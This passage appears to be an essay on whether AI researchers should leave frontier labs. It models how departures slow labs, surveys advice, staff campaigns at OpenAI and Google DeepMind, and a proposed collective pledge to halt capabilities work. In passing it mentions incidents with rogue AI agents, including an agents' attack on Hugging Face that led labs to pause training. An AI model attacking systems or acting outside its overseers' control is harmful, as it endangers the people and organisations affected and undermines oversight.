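Impatient researchers may object that specialized AI is the slow way to cure disease. A general system could work on thousands of diseases at once and improve its own methods, while Insilico can take only a limited number of drugs through trials. Recursive and Discovery Loop both plan to automate AI research first and then turn to other sciences. If that plan works, years spent on one drug could seem like a poor use of time, because people die waiting for cures.

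But faster invention would save little time unless testing speeds up too. If AI had designed rentosertib instantly, patients would get it about a year and a half earlier. The trials would still take years, because doctors have to wait to see whether people's lungs get worse. General AI also needs experiments. Fernholz reports in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* that frontier models made little progress on five open problems in materials science when the startup Discovered Materials gave them several days on each. Newer models may do better, but researchers may have to make new materials to get some of the missing knowledge.

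Specialized AI has also produced one of the field's greatest scientific successes. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two Google DeepMind researchers a share of a Nobel Prize. A frontier lab built it, so it doesn't show that a small company could have done the same.

General AI's biggest advantage might be in choosing better drugs to test. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a system that modeled the body well enough to predict failures would save far more time than one that designed molecules faster. A researcher who wants quick cures could work on this problem without building superintelligence. Insilico already uses a program, inClinico, to predict how its trials will turn out, and the rentosertib results will help show how far to trust it.

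## Whether a departure slows the lab, and the case for staying to press for change

When a researcher leaves for a better job, the lab may hire someone else. The race would then continue at almost the same speed, and the lab would have one fewer worried researcher. A researcher who stays may be able to push for change because the lab depends on them.

### How much work the lab loses

Economists estimate replacement using two numbers. When pay rises by 1%, employers cut hiring by e_D percent (the elasticity of demand), and the number of willing workers grows by e_S percent (the elasticity of supply).

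When one researcher withdraws, labs bid for the people who remain, and pay rises a little. The higher pay attracts some new researchers and persuades labs to make do with slightly fewer. Pay stops rising once these two adjustments add up to one person. The new recruits make up e_S / (e_D + e_S) of the gap, and nobody fills the rest:

fall in employment = e_D / (e_D + e_S)

| Situation | e_D | e_S | Fall in employment |
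|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay attracts many replacements | 0.5 | 2 | 0.20 of a worker |
| Higher pay attracts few replacements | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 of a worker |
| Few replacements, but labs will pay almost anything | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 of a worker |

The figure of 0.20 might describe ordinary software engineers, whom labs can recruit from thousands of other companies. The figure for senior researchers is probably closer to 0.67, because hardly anyone could learn to train a frontier model within a year, even if pay rose. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes the best of them as extraordinarily scarce, which helps to explain the enormous pay offers of 2025.

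Those offers mostly moved researchers from one lab to another. A lab that loses a senior researcher can often hire a replacement from a rival, which then has the vacancy. The industry as a whole loses two-thirds of a researcher, but the lab that the researcher left may lose nothing. Even the 0.67 figure may be too high, since labs that pay so much may be unwilling to leave positions unfilled. In that case the loss is closer to 0.17. Nobody seems to have measured either elasticity for frontier researchers.

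The formula also treats all workers as equally good. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) points out that an applicant who gets an offer is probably better than the next person on the list, so if they decline, the lab loses some quality even if it fills the post. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, thought the company wouldn't care if 100 random research engineers quit. He believed a few stars drive each team, and only their departure would hurt the company (Turner 2026, *Why I left Google DeepMind*).

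If 1,000 researchers together set the pace of progress, losing two-thirds of one researcher's work for a year would delay progress by about six hours. Losing a star who does the work of 20 colleagues, and whom nobody can replace, would delay it by a week. The real delays are probably shorter, because progress also depends on computing power, and the lab can immediately give the star's share of it to someone else.

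Replacement also affects the job the researcher moves to. A safety nonprofit with money for ten posts will usually fill all ten with or without this researcher, who therefore adds only the difference between their work and what the next-best candidate would have done. A researcher who pays for their own research, or takes a post that has been vacant for months, adds much more.

### The selection effect

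In a 2026 forum discussion that included Leo Gao, one commenter argued that when a worried researcher quits, the replacement is slightly less competent and much less aware of the risk. He thought that if large numbers had quit years ago, the incidents with rogue agents would have happened about a year later, at labs that disclosed less and had no interest in a pause. His rough guess was that persuading worried people to leave might slow the field by 1% and make it 10% less aware of the danger.

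This objection is strongest when the lab can easily replace the people who leave. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers are worried, 100 of those leave, and new recruits are as likely to be worried as the original staff were. If the lab replaces 80 of the 100, it loses 2% of its researchers. If it replaces only 33, it loses nearly 7%. The worried share falls from 30% to about 23% in both cases, so the selection effect does similar damage, but the slowdown that might make up for it is more than three times as large when replacements are scarce.

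lc's answer to this kind of objection is that worried staff may not be restraining anyone, in which case the lab loses no caution when they go. OpenAI's history gives lc some support. Many of its safety researchers left in 2024, yet two years later the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and invited outsiders to investigate it, and hundreds of its staff signed "Pacing the Frontier". Either the departures filtered the staff less than the objection implies, or worried people kept joining. But it was employees who had stayed who signed the statement, so the example also shows that a lab's worried staff do something with their position.

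Another commenter thought the first had made the wrong comparison, because a person who quits can put the same effort into opposing the company from outside. He believed Daniel Kokotajlo had done more good that way than he could have by staying. If the commenter is right, the selection effect is a stronger objection to leaving quietly for a hospital software company than to leaving and campaigning.

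The effect of departures on a lab's caution also depends on who leaves. If the request persuades only researchers who were already worried about the risk, the lab loses the people it most needs to keep it cautious. Losing researchers who had never thought about the risk before the request would leave the lab about as cautious as it was.

### When AI agents can do the job

Labs can now give some of a departed researcher's work to AI agents. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, up from an estimated less than 1% in February. The company uses "leading" to mean that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated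 research intern", Axios reported.

Agents make the employment formula a misleading measure of how much a departure slows a lab. As agents get better at replacing people, labs cut hiring more when pay rises, so e_D goes up. With an e_D of 4 and an e_S of 0.5, one departure reduces employment by 0.89 of a worker. But the lab leaves the post empty because agents can do the work, so its research hardly slows.

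AI agents may make some researchers harder to replace while the agents still need people to choose their tasks and judge their results. If a researcher leaves and no colleague can do this as well, the lab loses some of the agents' output along with the researcher's own.

AI staff told CNN that they expect to lose bargaining power as AI gets better at improving itself. One researcher who had recently left a top company said models would be able to replace many of the staff (Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026)). Axios found researchers who worried that they were running out of time to earn a premium for their expertise.

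This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to stay for years, reach a senior position and refuse to cooperate at the critical moment, because by then a refusal may do the lab very little harm. Resignations will lose force in the same way. Researchers who intend to use their leverage, whether by refusing or resigning, have a reason to use it soon.

### Two answers on whether to work at a lab

Several software engineers have asked Joe Rogero, who writes about AI risk, whether to work at a frontier lab, and he always says no. He thinks the labs' main product is research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that no lab is on track to align them. He also objects to joining only to do safety work, because he believes most of the labs' safety work enables or excuses further scaling, and that working there gradually changes what people think and study.

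Rogero has more sympathy for people who stay to raise the alarm, but he doubts it will work. Labs reserve the most important information for senior staff, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and there may never be a single event clear enough to convince outsiders. He advises current lab employees to leave as well, and suggests they move to policy and technical governance, at places such as the AI Futures Project or RAND, or to research and testing groups such as METR, Apollo and Redwood.

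80,000 Hours answers "it's complicated", drawing on three surveys of people it considers experts. It recommends lab jobs in alignment research, governance, safety policy and information security, because they can reduce risk even at a company that is increasing it overall. It advises against jobs building more powerful models, or in sales, marketing, fundraising or human resources, unless readers trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping them. It also advises people who take a lab job to keep friends and savings outside the company and be ready to quit.

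80,000 Hours considers fine-tuning and applications less likely than scaling to speed up dangerous AI. But it last substantially updated that advice in August 2024, just before labs began to get large gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. The advice therefore offers little reassurance to a researcher who works on that kind of training today.

Rogero and 80,000 Hours disagree less than they seem to about what someone who does capabilities work should do. Both reject the excuse that somebody else would do the job anyway, and both would usually steer a pretraining specialist toward something else. They disagree about whether moving to the same lab's safety team is enough. 80,000 Hours also allows that an unusually responsible lab might deserve help staying ahead, and many people at Anthropic believe this about their employer. 80,000 Hours discloses that a cofounder of its largest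 funder is married to Anthropic's president.

Gao works at OpenAI under a stricter rule than most of his colleagues. In the forum discussion, he described a pledge that would forbid him to work directly on improving RLHF or on the document that specifies how OpenAI's models should behave. He said he had never done such work, despite many opportunities. A researcher can follow a rule like this without asking anyone, unless a manager assigns the forbidden work.

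### What staff have won by staying

A researcher who signs letters but keeps training the next model hasn't met the request to stop capabilities work. Staying counts as an alternative only if the researcher moves to other work, as Gao's rule requires, or if their pressure achieves more than stopping would.

OpenAI's staff seem to have won the most. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push the company from resisting regulation toward working with lawmakers. OpenAI backed an Illinois transparency bill and, very late, a California bill to require independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized.

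The staff may be taking too much credit for these concessions. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company bases its policies on what it sees in its own technology, and people close to the companies said executives were also responding to a public backlash. Still, an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. None of the concessions required OpenAI to train fewer models.

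By early August, 1,324 people had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter requesting government help with tools to slow AI, according to Willison (2026). The companies responded more than the government did. The day after the letter's publication, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, Axios reported. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their agents' attacks, partly because of concerns like those in the letter. But on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't (Axios).

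Jacob Coxon's resignation that month led some employees to organize. The Irish Times, reprinting a New York Times report, describes the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants stronger safeguards and a way for workers to act together to hold a company to its safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the coalition and encouraged people still at the labs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". No company is yet known to have conceded anything to the coalition.

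Some staff also asked their executives for a pause. Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, which is much less than agreeing to stop. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026), in late November some researchers at the two companies still wanted to halt all training of new models, and some staff suspected that their leaders cared too much about winning.

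Other insiders have addressed the public instead of their employers. On frominside.ai, the nonprofit Palisade Research has published 12 of its 22 interviews with current and former lab staff. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more. He says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. The interviewees wanted attention and got some press coverage.

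Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are overrepresented, which limits what a capabilities researcher can learn from the interviews. Nanda studies how models work internally, so his reason for staying doesn't apply to someone whose job is to make models more capable.

### Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

Turner has published the most detailed account of an attempt to change a lab from inside. The attempt concerned military and police work rather than the pace of AI, but it tested how much a few determined employees can do. He began in January 2026, after officers of the US Department of Homeland Security killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the department's agencies. He soon also tried to stop a Pentagon deal that would let the military use Google's AI for any lawful purpose.

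Turner decided he might need only one ally, Jeff Dean, who was then Google's chief scientist and had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Within about two days, some 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose such a deal. Several senior employees also signaled they would support Dean if he confronted Google's chief executive.

Turner spent vacation days writing a 25-page counterproposal so that Dean would have something specific to demand. It included contract language and a plan for a seven-person review body, with two members from the cloud business. The body could delay a contract by at most ten days. If Google's leaders overrode its advice, all AI employees would read about it in a yearly report.

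Dean did not take up the idea of leading this body. Turner then wrote to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. As far as Turner knows, they never did. News of the signed deal came out in late April, and he resigned. He describes the contract's limits on weapons and surveillance as non-binding. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), Google says it still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

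The campaign did achieve something. Dean publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, and Turner recruited 8 of the 18 signatories from Google DeepMind. A former official told The New York Times that these signatures had added to the Pentagon's doubts about relying on Google. Turner thinks the contract would have contained at least some binding terms if Dean had threatened to leave, but this is a guess, and as far as he knows nobody made such a threat.

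Dean left Google in August. Turner welcomed the departure as honoring the 2018 pledge, but noted that no public information connects it to the Pentagon deal. Dean left to start Discovery Loop, so the move was hardly a victory for anyone worried about the pace of AI.

Larger campaigns against military work have had mixed results. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. Several resigned, and Google abandoned the project, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. In 2026 nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to resist military pressure to loosen their limits (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). More than 600 Google employees later asked their chief executive to refuse classified work, but Google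 and OpenAI both made military deals anyway.

One reason for the difference may be that refusing had become more dangerous. The Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for holding to its limits, and Turner thinks fear of the Trump administration kept many senior people quiet. DeepMind's UK staff have since tried something stronger than a petition by launching a bid for what would be the first union at a frontier lab, as Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.

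### A pledge to stop together

Executives can see from a petition how many people object, and from a conditional pledge they could also see how many would act. A researcher might promise to stop capabilities work on March 1 if at least 60% of the pretraining staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make the same promise. If too few sign, nobody has to stop. Economists call this an assurance contract. Crowdfunding works the same way, with backers paying only if the project reaches its target.

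The pledge answers the replacement objection because it also commits the likely replacements. If 500 senior researchers stop at once, and the elasticity of demand (e_D) is 1 and the elasticity of supply (e_S) is 0.5, the industry has a net loss of about 333 researchers. If most of the people who could fill their posts have also signed, e_S might fall to 0.1, and the net loss would be about 455. A lab couldn't solve the problem by hiring from a rival, because the rival's staff would have stopped too. For the same reason, the pledge should appeal to researchers who stay because they fear that a less careful company would win. If the signers stay in their jobs and refuse only capabilities work, the lab also keeps its worried staff.

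OpenAI's employees have shown that a collective threat can work. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Their threat was believable partly because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. But they also wanted to keep doing work they enjoyed under a boss they liked, whereas researchers who pledged to stop capabilities work would be giving that up.

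There is some evidence that lab staff would make sacrifices for safety. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he expected many colleagues across the industry would too (Slashdot). But he gave up nothing by writing this, and the staff whose participation matters most work in pretraining, not safety.

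Turner avoided building a large coalition because he thought a company could easily break one. It could offer the most senior members retention bonuses of $15 million. If a few accepted, the others would no longer know who was still committed, and each would conclude that quitting alone was pointless. The pledge's condition keeps signers from having to quit alone, but it also lets the company stop the pledge from taking effect by paying just enough of them to stay that the total remains below the threshold.

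Keeping the names secret until enough people have signed would make this harder. An outside lawyer could hold the list and check that each signer really works at a lab. Many staff would probably insist on secrecy, since 267 of the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the first day did so anonymously, according to akrolsmir. The threshold is also hard to choose, because the labs can manage without a small number of signers, but a pledge that requires too many will never take effect. Signers would also have to agree in advance on what counts as capabilities work, or many of them might decide on March 1 that their own project is exempt.

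A pledge that covers three companies leaves out the rest. Turner told NDTV in October that OpenAI and Anthropic should each slow down on their own. But he also asked how long it would be before another company, such as Meta, DeepSeek or SpaceX, carried on. He thinks the United States and China will have to coordinate. A stoppage could give them time to do that and put pressure on Washington, but it couldn't bind researchers in China.

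The legal risk depends on what people promise to do. Employees can generally resign whenever they like, so a pledge to resign is the simplest, though they would lose unvested shares and some would lose their visas. Staying and refusing part of the job is riskier. US law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it mostly excludes managers and usually doesn't protect people who do only the parts of the job they accept. Staff could argue that a risk of death is a working condition, though no court seems to have considered this for AI. Even when workers strike lawfully for better pay, an American employer can hire permanent replacements.

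British law protects a strike only if a union has called it after a ballot, over a dispute with the members' own employer. DeepMind's London staff would therefore lack protection if they stopped work in support of staff at Anthropic.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and two people told The New York Times that the labs feared it would apply to an agreement to slow down (The Irish Times). US law largely exempts employees who organize over their own work, but the exemption would be less certain if executives helped organize the pledge, because the pledge could then look like a deal between the companies. The organizers would need a labor lawyer before they collected the first signature, and a fund to pay the signers' salaries if the labs stopped paying them.
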